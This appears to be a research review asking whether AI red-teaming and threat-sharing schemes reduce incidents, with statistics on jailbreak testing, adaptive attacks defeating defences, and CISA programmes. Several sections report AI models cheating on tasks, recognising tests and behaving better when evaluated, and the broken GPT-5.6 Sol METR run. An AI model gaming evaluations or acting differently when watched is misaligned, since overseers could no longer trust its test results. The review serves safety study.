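| Flaws fixed | The bank closes 10 of them | Patchy, and mostly from companies' own accounts |
| Effort needed to find the next flaw | An expert needs two days instead of an hour | A few measurements, mainly by UK AISI |
| Incidents in use | Criminals hijack the assistant twice this year, down from five times last year | Individual cases, but no rates |

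The number of flaws found is the easiest result to publish. UK AISI, for example, reports that its biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities". A high count can mean that the product is weak or that the testers are good. The number of fixes is more informative, but fixing ten of twelve known flaws won't prevent an incident if attackers use one of the other two, or one that nobody found.

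The effort needed to get past safeguards is closer to what matters to an attacker. The best-known figure is UK AISI's finding that the time needed rose 40-fold, to more than seven hours, for biological misuse. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The two results concern different kinds of misuse, so they can't show whether safeguards improved in between.

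The evidence on incidents consists only of individual cases, such as the break-ins of summer 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, notes that technical safeguards have not all been "equally proven in the real world".

Comparing incident counts between companies would be misleading, because the companies that do the most red-teaming also tend to have the most capable models, which attract the most attackers. They probably monitor misuse more closely too, so they would record more incidents even if they suffered fewer. A better study might red-team a company's similar products in random order and count confirmed misuse of each one before and after. A company could also check how many of the real attacks in its records used methods its red team had already reported. Either study would need data that companies rarely publish.

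### What does a clean test result prove?

Suppose testers make 1,000 independent, random attempts to jailbreak a model and all of them fail. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The test therefore rules out success rates above roughly 0.3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. A rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 successes in a million attempts. The true rate may be far lower, but to show that it was below one in a million, the testers would need about three million attempts with no successes.

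Real attackers make the problem worse because they don't choose their attempts at random. If one prompt in 10,000 gets past the safeguards, a test of 1,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of finding none that work. But an attacker changes the wording after each refusal, follows up on anything that looks promising, and reuses any prompt that works. If the attacker posts that prompt online, the success rate among people who copy it could be close to 100%.

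The 1,000 attempts may not be independent either. If an automated tool starts with 30 ideas and rewords each one dozens of times, the test may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials. The limit would then be about 10%, not 0.3%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar warning about its alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The company expanded these tests a few days after publication.

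### How many flaws are left?

Two red teams can estimate how many flaws they have both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 5 are the same. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If its 15 flaws are also a quarter of all the flaws in the product, the total is about 60. The teams have found 30 different flaws between them, so about 30 remain.

Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing animals. The method assumes that the teams work independently, that every flaw is equally easy to find, that the product doesn't change, and that someone can tell when two reports describe the same flaw. The estimate is also imprecise when the teams find few flaws in common. With four shared flaws instead of five, it would be 75, and with six it would be 50.

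The estimate is usually too low because some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose the product has 210 flaws, of which 10 are obvious and 200 are obscure. One team finds 8 obvious flaws and 12 obscure ones, and the other finds 6 obvious and 9 obscure. On average they would share about five flaws, nearly all of them obvious. The calculation would again give about 60 flaws in total, and the teams would not know that about 180 remained undiscovered. The estimate can also be too high if the teams deliberately search different parts of the product, because they will then share few flaws however many there are.

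*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) explains that an estimate of this kind applies to a static codebase, and that developers who change their code quickly may add flaws faster than they fix them. AI products are not static, since a company may change the model, its filters and the tools it can use within a few months. It is also hard to decide what counts as one flaw in a model. For example, a trick that works in both French and Thai might need one repair or two.

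*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) draws on the theory of computing and argues that there is no reason to think defenders could ever run out of software flaws to find. It recommends distributing patches quickly and building systems that can withstand a successful attack. The second recommendation suits AI agents well. If a bank's assistant needs a person to approve every large payment, a hijacker will find it harder to steal money, even with an attack that no red team has seen.

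### Do defences survive testers who adapt?

Many published defences do well against a fixed list of attacks but badly against an attacker who studies the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and agent hijacking. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported near-zero attack success rates. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

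Two of the defences make the user's request stand out from the other text that an agent reads. The attack success rate was as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks, but above 95% for both defences with adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which more than 500 participants found hundreds of successful attacks on the same two defences.

These conditions strongly favoured the attackers. Nasr and colleagues gave them plenty of computing power because the aim was to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. They also tested each defence in isolation, whereas a commercial system usually combines several and may ban an account that keeps triggering its filters. The results are strong evidence that developers should not trust a low score on a fixed test, but they do not show that an ordinary criminal could defeat a well-protected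 product 90% of the time.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive hijacking attacks on small open-weight models. On one model, the average success rate of the best attack on each defence rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when the attacks could adapt. On another, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones.

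Success rates from different tests are also hard to compare. One company may count an attack as successful if it works once in ten attempts, while another may try each attack only once. They may also use different harmful requests and grade the answers differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues for checking what these rates measure before using them to rank systems.

### Do repairs carry over to new attacks?

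Companies train models on known attacks in the hope that the models will also resist new ones, but the gains often carry over only a little. The 2026 study of small models found that this training remained brittle when the examples covered too few attack strategies. For example, a model might learn to ignore fake messages from a boss but still obey a fake security notice.

Small changes to an old attack can be enough to defeat a defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes how the researchers Schwinn and Geisler defeated Circuit Breakers, a well-known defence, by making three changes to the attack its developers had used to test it. The modified attack succeeded every time on both of the models released with the defence.

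The best evidence that successive repairs can strengthen safeguards comes from UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, which became much harder to defeat after several rounds of attacks and fixes. OpenAI ran three other campaigns on these safeguards, which took more than 5,000 hours in total. Repeated testing seems more useful than a single round because it shows whether a repair blocked a whole method or only one version of it. However, nobody has published a count of real attempts at biological misuse before and after this work, so the evidence covers only the effort needed to defeat the safeguards.

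### Models that recognise a test

Some red-teaming tests for harmful things a model might do by itself, such as deceiving its user or cheating on a task. The results are less reliable if the model can detect that it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it would in normal use.

Models are good at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models in the study from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each did better than the same company's older ones. Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American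 models within months, according to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so the scores measure the models' ability to recognise a test. The scores do not show how often a model thinks about being tested when nobody asks, or whether this changes its behaviour.

Anthropic has tried to measure how evaluation awareness affects Claude's behaviour by examining the model's internal activity during automated audits. According to company figures reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, investigators linked the model's sense that it was being tested to a specific choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little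 or no estimate of how the model would otherwise have behaved, so readers cannot tell whether to be slightly or seriously less confident in the audit.

An experiment on Anthropic's Fable models suggests that describing a task as part of a benchmark can greatly reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line that called it part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7% but barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered only one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

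OpenAI researchers found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, such as what to do after encountering a warning or a restriction. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially improved its results when the explanation was right and worsened them when it was wrong. For instance, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real use.

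Other studies differ on how much a model's stated suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises research in which models that mention being tested tend to behave more safely. It also cites an experiment on open-weight models in which adding or removing such remarks had at most a small effect on the models' answers. Both findings can be true if the remarks are a sign of something else in the model that affects its behaviour.

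Safety training can make it harder to tell whether red-teaming reduces incidents. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert bad behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test. A company that retrained a model after a red-team finding, then repeated the same kind of test, could easily mistake that recognition for a successful fix.

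Some evaluators have limited their conclusions when they doubted their tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. After GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests in June, METR (2026) did not consider any of the resulting numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, and relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

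A model's ability to recognise tests is less of a problem when people attack its safeguards. If a tester gets instructions for making a nerve agent, the jailbreak works, whether or not the model recognised the test. A refusal is weaker evidence about the safeguards, since the model may have refused partly because the request looked like a test.

### Evidence from ordinary software

Companies have paid outsiders to find software flaws since the 1990s, so there is much more data on ordinary bugs than on jailbreaks. Even for ordinary bugs, most studies count flaws rather than incidents.

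Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, came closest to measuring the benefit. They studied more than 31,000 reports of security flaws in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source code behind Google Chrome. Fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found it, so they looked at how often a second person independently reported the same flaw. This happened to about 9% of flaws in the versions the public uses. The chance that someone else would find a flaw is probably higher, because criminals do not report what they find and bounty programmes seldom pay for duplicates.

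Atefi and colleagues also found that discoveries came in clusters, which suggests that there are a limited number of easy flaws and many difficult ones that are each rarely found. A bounty can therefore use up the easy flaws before criminals find them. Outsiders and the browsers' own security teams tended to find different kinds of flaw, which is a good reason to pay for both.

Researchers could identify only 37 flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had used. Most repairs may have prevented nothing, because no attacker would have bothered with the flaws they fixed, or they may have come early enough to stop attackers from using those flaws. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right. The exploited flaws were more severe than the ones outsiders usually reported, so bounty hunters were not always looking for the kinds of flaws attackers used.

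Higher rewards can change where security researchers look for flaws. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) examines a Google programme that raised its payments in July 2024. Excluding flaws in Google's cloud products, the number of high-value reports increased after the change, but the total number of reports did not.

Bug reports can fall even when a model has not become safer. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) studied 35 bounty programmes and found that each new programme drew researchers away from existing ones. If an AI company receives fewer reports in the month that a competitor starts offering larger rewards, the reason may be that researchers have switched programmes.

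Penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to break into its systems, is the nearest equivalent to a private red team. Atefi and colleagues point out that these teams are limited in size and expertise, whereas a popular product may face a huge number of attackers with different skills. There seems to be no good study of whether companies that buy penetration tests suffer fewer break-ins as a result.

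The software evidence applies best to flaws in the ordinary code around a model, such as those in ChatGPT Agent that let an attacker take over a session. It applies less well to jailbreaks, which are harder to fix permanently. Jailbreaks are probably also more likely to be rediscovered, since anyone who can write can look for them and many jailbreaks work on several companies' models. This makes each fix more valuable if it lasts.

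### Protection or reassurance?

The best argument for red-teaming is that companies have fixed specific flaws it found before anyone is known to have exploited them. The clearest example is OpenAI's quick repair of the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI acknowledges that CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find them. Criminals could have used the same tool, so it is quite plausible that one of them would eventually have found the flaws.

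Testing can also lead a company to delay or restrict a release. Anthropic, for instance, offers Mythos 5 only by invitation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company showed the US government what its GPT-5.6 models could do and then, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of trusted partners. Restrictions like these reduce the number of possible attackers even if every flaw remains. But they are stronger evidence that it is useful to test what models can do than that it is useful to attack their safeguards, and it is unclear how much any red-team finding influenced the government's request.

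Critics think red-teaming often reassures people more than it protects them. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that companies cite it whenever people worry about AI, as evidence that they are already dealing with the problem. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also argues that red-teaming is sometimes more a performance than a way to reduce risk, and adds that many testers focus on the model and neglect the larger system around it.

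Several of the 2026 incidents began with weaknesses in the test environment, which supports the complaint that testing is too narrow. The criticism that red-teaming is only a performance is less convincing, because companies have made expensive changes in response to findings. Anthropic, for example, restructured its classifiers after a universal jailbreak.

Even genuine red-teaming can do harm if it reassures organisations into taking more risks. For example, a hospital might read that experts spent thousands of hours attacking a model, and so connect it to patients' records without limiting what it can send out. The red team may have removed dozens of flaws, but the hospital would be more exposed to the remaining ones than if it had kept the records separate. Nobody has measured how often organisations take extra risks for this reason, and counting the flaws fixed would not reveal it.

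## Does threat sharing reduce security incidents?

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of whether an AI threat-sharing scheme reduces incidents. The Frontier Model Forum has not described any attack that its warnings stopped, and most of the federal channels for AI are new or still in development. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls existing sharing practices fragmented and "structurally mismatched" to the speed of the threats, but does not measure their effect.

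Threat sharing has a much longer record in ordinary cybersecurity, where its most convincing successes are specific warnings to organisations whose systems attackers have already breached. There is much less evidence that sharing large volumes of data helps.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that passes threat indicators between participants' computers, since 2016. If a bank submits a malicious address, for example, a power company's security software can start blocking it without anyone having to read a report.

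In September 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general published an audit showing that CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) system had lost more than half of its participants and almost all of its data. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, CISA stopped promoting the system in May 2022 without explanation and could not tell the auditors what it cost. Most of the lost data had come from one federal agency, which left over unspecified security concerns. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the collection for federal agencies shrank from about 9.5 million indicators in 2021 to 0.4 million in 2022.

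The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), the DHS inspector general's follow-up a year later.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The recovery in 2024 came largely from a single cybersecurity platform, which joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal one. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so the combined total probably counts the same ones twice. Without that company, the collection open to all participants would have received roughly 550,000 indicators in 2024, compared with about 514,000 in 2023.

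AIS costs about $1 million a month, or about $114,000 a year per participant, though some participants are sharing centres with many members. Its benefits are hard to judge. The auditors asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied, all private organisations. The participants the auditors interviewed found AIS useful. An earlier review, covering 2019 and 2020, found that the information was not always good enough to identify and stop threats, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. Participants have told CISA that the volume of information bothers them less than the difficulty of picking out what matters to their own industry.

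CISA also used to share classified indicators with a few infrastructure companies. It shared none in 2024, having decided that sharing them cost more in technology and staff than "any assumed successes warranted". That is a bad sign for proposals to use secret intelligence to protect companies from AI threats.

The audits counted participants and indicators and checked whether CISA followed the law. They did not estimate how many attacks AIS had prevented. CISA promised to weigh the system's costs and benefits by 30 June 2026, but does not appear to have published the result.

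### Warnings to ransomware victims

Ransomware gangs usually spend some time inside a network before they lock its files. Since late 2022, CISA has used this time to warn victims. For example, a security researcher might notice a hospital's computer contacting a server that a gang controls and tell CISA. CISA then contacts the hospital so that its staff can disconnect the computer.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA sent more than 1,200 of these warnings in 2023 and more than 2,100 in 2024. The total had reached 4,300 by August 2025. CISA estimates that the warnings saved victims more than $9 billion, which is about $2.1 million per warning. For that estimate to be right, either nearly every warning prevented an expensive attack or a minority prevented extremely expensive ones.

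*Key Cyber Initiatives from CISA*, which Greene wrote when he led the agency's cybersecurity work, makes the narrower and more believable claim that the warnings kept gangs from encrypting the files of at least 154 healthcare organisations in 2023. That count is right only if the gangs would otherwise have succeeded in every case. Some of the organisations might have noticed the intruder themselves, and CISA has not published a comparison with similar organisations that it failed to reach in time.

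These warnings are still the best evidence that sharing prevents incidents. Each one concerned attackers who were already inside and went to the one organisation that could act, and CISA could find out afterwards whether that organisation had lost its files. None of this is true of a typical AIS indicator.

The programme was also fragile because one employee, David Stern, sent all the warnings. He resigned in December 2025 rather than accept a forced transfer to another agency. CISA said the work would continue, but people familiar with it told Cybersecurity Dive that it depended on tips from researchers who trusted Stern, and that private groups were reconsidering how they dealt with CISA. Recipients also have to trust the warnings, and some suspect a scam, according to DeGrazia in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*.

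### The list of exploited flaws

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists software flaws that attackers are already using. Civilian federal agencies must fix each one by a deadline, and anyone else can use the list to decide what to fix first.

The security firm Bitsight compared how quickly organisations fixed listed and unlisted flaws in *A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog* (2024). The Record reports that the median repair time was 174 days for listed flaws, 3.5 times faster than for the rest, which implies a median of about 600 days for unlisted flaws. The gap depended on severity. Organisations fixed critical flaws 2.6 times faster if they were on the list, but there was almost no difference for medium ones, according to Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?*

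The list is probably only partly responsible. CISA adds a flaw only if attackers have used it and a remedy exists, and both are reasons to fix it quickly even if it isn't listed. A better test would check whether repairs of each flaw sped up in the week after CISA listed it, compared with repairs of similar flaws that attackers were using but CISA had not yet listed.

Deadlines also seem to help. SC Media's *Accelerated patching found with CISA KEV catalog-listed flaws* reports that federal agencies were 63% more likely than other organisations to meet them, and that 40% of the others met them without being required to. This comparison is somewhat fairer because both groups were fixing flaws from the same list, though agencies differ from companies in many ways.

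Quicker repairs do not necessarily mean fewer break-ins. The median repair still takes 174 days, which gives attackers months to use a publicly known flaw. The security firm Qualys studied a billion repair records from 10,000 organisations over four years. VPN Central's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* reports that the share of critical flaws still open after a week rose from 56% to 63%, while the volume of flaws the organisations handled grew 6.5-fold. Gold Eagle faces the same difficulty, because a hospital that is told which flaw is urgent still needs enough engineers to fix it.

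### How much does any one organisation see?

Companies can also buy threat intelligence. *A different cup of TI?* (2020) compared two leading vendors' indicators for 22 groups of attackers that both claimed to track. On average, 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators overlapped. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, one vendor typically listed it a month after the other.

Low overlap could mean that each vendor sees only a small part of what attackers do. The method for estimating how many flaws two red teams have missed can also estimate how many addresses two vendors have missed. If each vendor lists 1,000 addresses for one group and 30 appear on both lists, the group has about 33,000 addresses (1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 30), and the two lists together cover only 6% of them. The vendors have different customers in different places, so this estimate probably overstates how many they miss. Some of the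 listed addresses may also be wrong. *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019) measured a wide range of public and commercial feeds and found significant limitations in using them for their stated purpose.

This supports pooling information, because a member of a sharing group will often learn something new. It also gives reason to doubt that any group sees enough to warn its members of most attacks.

However, public warnings often exist before an attack. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026) examined 54 attacks on critical infrastructure between 2010 and 2024 and, for comparison, 12 flaws or advisories that had led to no publicly reported harm. It looked for public information connected to each case, such as a report on the gang responsible. Among the items that appeared on or before the day of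 an attack, the median lead time was 23 days.

Some sources were much better than others at separating attacks from false alarms. One series of US government alerts had covered 15 of the 54 attacks and none of the 12 comparison cases. CISA's list of exploited flaws, which Emeksiz and colleagues grouped with some joint advisories, had covered 9 attacks and 4 comparison cases. The list is for deciding what to repair, so including those 4 cases is not a failure. But a company that treated every new entry as a sign of an imminent attack would waste a lot of time.

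The 23 days don't show that the warnings worked. Emeksiz and colleagues included only attacks with at least one public signal by the day of the attack, which excluded those that came without warning, and all 54 attacks they included went ahead. In December 2023, American agencies published an advisory about a gang's attacks on healthcare, and 64 days later the same gang attacked the payments company Change Healthcare.

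### What sharing does to security budgets

Economists have worried that organisations that receive more warnings will spend less on their own security. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models companies that each spend on security until another dollar would save less than a dollar in losses. When they share information, each can reach the same level of security for less money, so each cuts its spending. Security improves only if the shared information adds more protection than the cuts remove.

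Suppose two banks each spend $4 million a year on security and expect to lose $4 million a year to attacks. In this example, a bank's expected loss in millions is 16 divided by its protection, also in millions. Once the banks start sharing, every dollar one spends also gives the other 50 cents' worth of protection. Each can then cut its budget to about $2.7 million and still have $4 million worth of protection. This lowers each bank's total costs from $8 million to about $6.7 million without reducing its expected losses to attacks.

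If both banks had kept spending $4 million, their losses would have fallen by a third and their total costs would still have been $6.7 million. But either bank could save money by cutting its own budget while the other kept paying. Gordon and colleagues also expect companies to take information without sending any, unless something rewards them for contributing. AIS fits this prediction fairly well, since one company supplied most of its data in 2024.

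Other models give more reason for optimism. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, found that sharing and spending on security can reinforce each other, because a company with better tools can do more with a warning. Fisher (2003) describes a Harvard model in which companies that share data about attacks become less attractive targets. If the first victim warns the others, an attacker can use a method against the group only once. But the attacker may then target companies outside the group, in which case members are safer and the total number of attacks stays the same.

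### Can a warning arrive in time?

Suppose criminals attack 100 organisations at an even rate over ten days. A warning takes effect at the end of the third day, when 70 organisations have yet to be hit. If half of them act on it, the warning prevents 35 attacks. If the criminals had finished in ten hours, the same warning would have prevented none.

| Warning takes effect after | Attacks prevented in a ten-day campaign | Attacks prevented in a ten-hour campaign |
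|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | About 50 | 45 |
| 3 hours | 49 | 35 |
| 3 days | 35 | 0 |

The delay in sharing a threat includes the time it takes to notice the first attack, write the warning, send it and act on it. DeGrazia reports that CISA can warn a ransomware victim in under an hour, but some gangs gain full control of a network within eight or nine minutes of getting in. A warning can still help after that, because the gang has more work to do before it locks the files.

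AI agents could shorten the whole campaign. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours to break into UK AISI's unmonitored Zero Energy network. A human team working at that speed has to attack networks one after another, but someone with 100 copies of a model could attack 100 networks in the same 15 hours. A sharing group that meets weekly, or a government office that must clear each warning with lawyers, would be far too slow.

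Software can send and apply warnings in seconds, as AIS does, but mistakes then spread just as quickly. If someone accidentally submits a legitimate supplier's address, hundreds of hospitals could block it before anyone checks.

The developer of the attacker's model may be able to act faster than any of the victims. If the agents run on the developer's servers, closing one set of accounts stops them in all 100 networks at once. A victim might therefore do more good by quickly reaching the right person at the developer than by warning the other 99. This does not work with an open-weight model, which the attacker can run without the developer's help.

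Timing matters much less for information that stays useful for months. A hospital that learns in March how criminals hijack AI scheduling assistants can restrict what its assistant may send out, and it will be safer in June however fast the attack is. CISA's December 2026 advice on attacks with AI agents follows this logic. According to *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* (Geller, 2026), many long-standing security practices remain critical.

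### The centre for state and local governments

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) has served American state and local governments since the early 2000s. Federal money from 2005 let it monitor networks, share threat information and help with incidents, all free to members, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). CISA announced a $10 million cut in March 2025. Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) reports that the centre ran on emergency money until the end of September and now charges for membership.

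By mid-2026 MS-ISAC had lost more than half its members, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding*. The Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs it, said in *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* that staff cuts had at first harmed its threat intelligence but that automation had made up for this. The Center has a financial interest in saying so because it sells memberships, and even if the claim is true, the governments that left no longer get the full benefit.

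The timing was poor, because the MS-ISAC was the obvious body to warn small towns about the flaws that models such as Mythos were finding. In a May 2026 letter published by Senate Democrats (2026), Senator Chuck Schumer complained that Homeland Security had no effective plan for working with state and local governments on those flaws.

The cut could help researchers find out whether membership prevents incidents. Cybersecurity Dive reports that some states dropped out because they had already passed their budgets for the year. The timing of a state's budget has little to do with its security, so researchers could compare those states with similar ones that could still find the money. This would be fairer than comparing the towns that left with those that stayed, because many towns left for lack of money and probably spend less on security in general. No study appears to have compared the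 states in this way yet.

### Why is the effect so hard to measure?

A hospital that joins a sharing centre is probably larger and better at security than one that does not, and it may also attract more criminals. Joining can raise the number of incidents it records, because warnings help its staff notice intruders they would have missed. Any attacks the warnings prevent are not counted.

In *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Strada and Cimato (2025) conclude that no independent study gives a general estimate of how much threat intelligence reduces losses. They instead calculate when it would pay for itself. In their example, a financial firm spends $400,000 a year on threat intelligence, and a serious breach would cost it $5.82 million. If the intelligence cuts the firm's expected losses by 20%, it pays for itself only if the chance of such a breach is above 34% a year. The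 numbers are illustrative, but few firms could say with any confidence whether their own risk is above the break-even point.

Admitting members by lottery would give much better evidence. Suppose 400 water companies want to join a threat-sharing centre that can admit only 100 every three months. If the centre draws lots for the order, the companies still waiting are a fair comparison for those already admitted. Researchers should count incidents from sources that do not depend on membership, such as insurance claims or the websites where ransomware gangs name their victims.

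CISA could do something similar with its ransomware warnings. When more tips arrive than its staff can handle at once, it could contact equally urgent cases in random order and check whether the organisations it reached first lost their files less often. The average wait would be no longer than it is now. Companies also pass warnings to one another, so a study of general alerts would need to randomise whole regions or industries.

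Such studies have to be large. If 5% of organisations suffer a serious attack each year and sharing cuts this to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The MS-ISAC is one of the few bodies that could run one. More than 5,000 organisations have joined its paid scheme, and statewide memberships make more than 25,000 local governments eligible, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Standing Strong Together*.

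### Would sharing between AI developers work better?

There are good reasons to expect more from sharing between AI developers than from AIS. Jailbreaks often work on more than one model, so a warning about one is more likely to matter to the recipient than a network address reported by an unrelated organisation. One fix can also protect every user of a hosted model, whereas an AIS indicator helps only the organisations that apply it. These advantages shrink if attackers can reword the jailbreak or switch to an open-weight model.

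Warnings from AI developers to hospitals or water companies will probably reduce security incidents no more than ordinary threat sharing does, because staff at the hospital or water company still have to receive the warning, believe it and find time to act.

The Forum has too few members for a lottery, but developers can measure some things that a hospital cannot. A developer that receives a jailbreak from a competitor can try it on its own model before fixing anything. If the jailbreak fails, the warning was unnecessary. If it works, the developer can fix the weakness and then search its records for customers who try the same method and fail. Those failed attempts are close to a direct count of prevented misuse, although some will come from researchers or curious users. The Forum could add up the results and publish them without describing any of the jailbreaks.

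A threat-sharing programme could run an experiment by sending a randomly chosen half of its least serious warnings at once and the rest a week later, then comparing how many attempts succeeded in each group during that week. It could not reasonably delay a warning about a jailbreak that helps people make weapons, so the experiment would leave out the cases that matter most.
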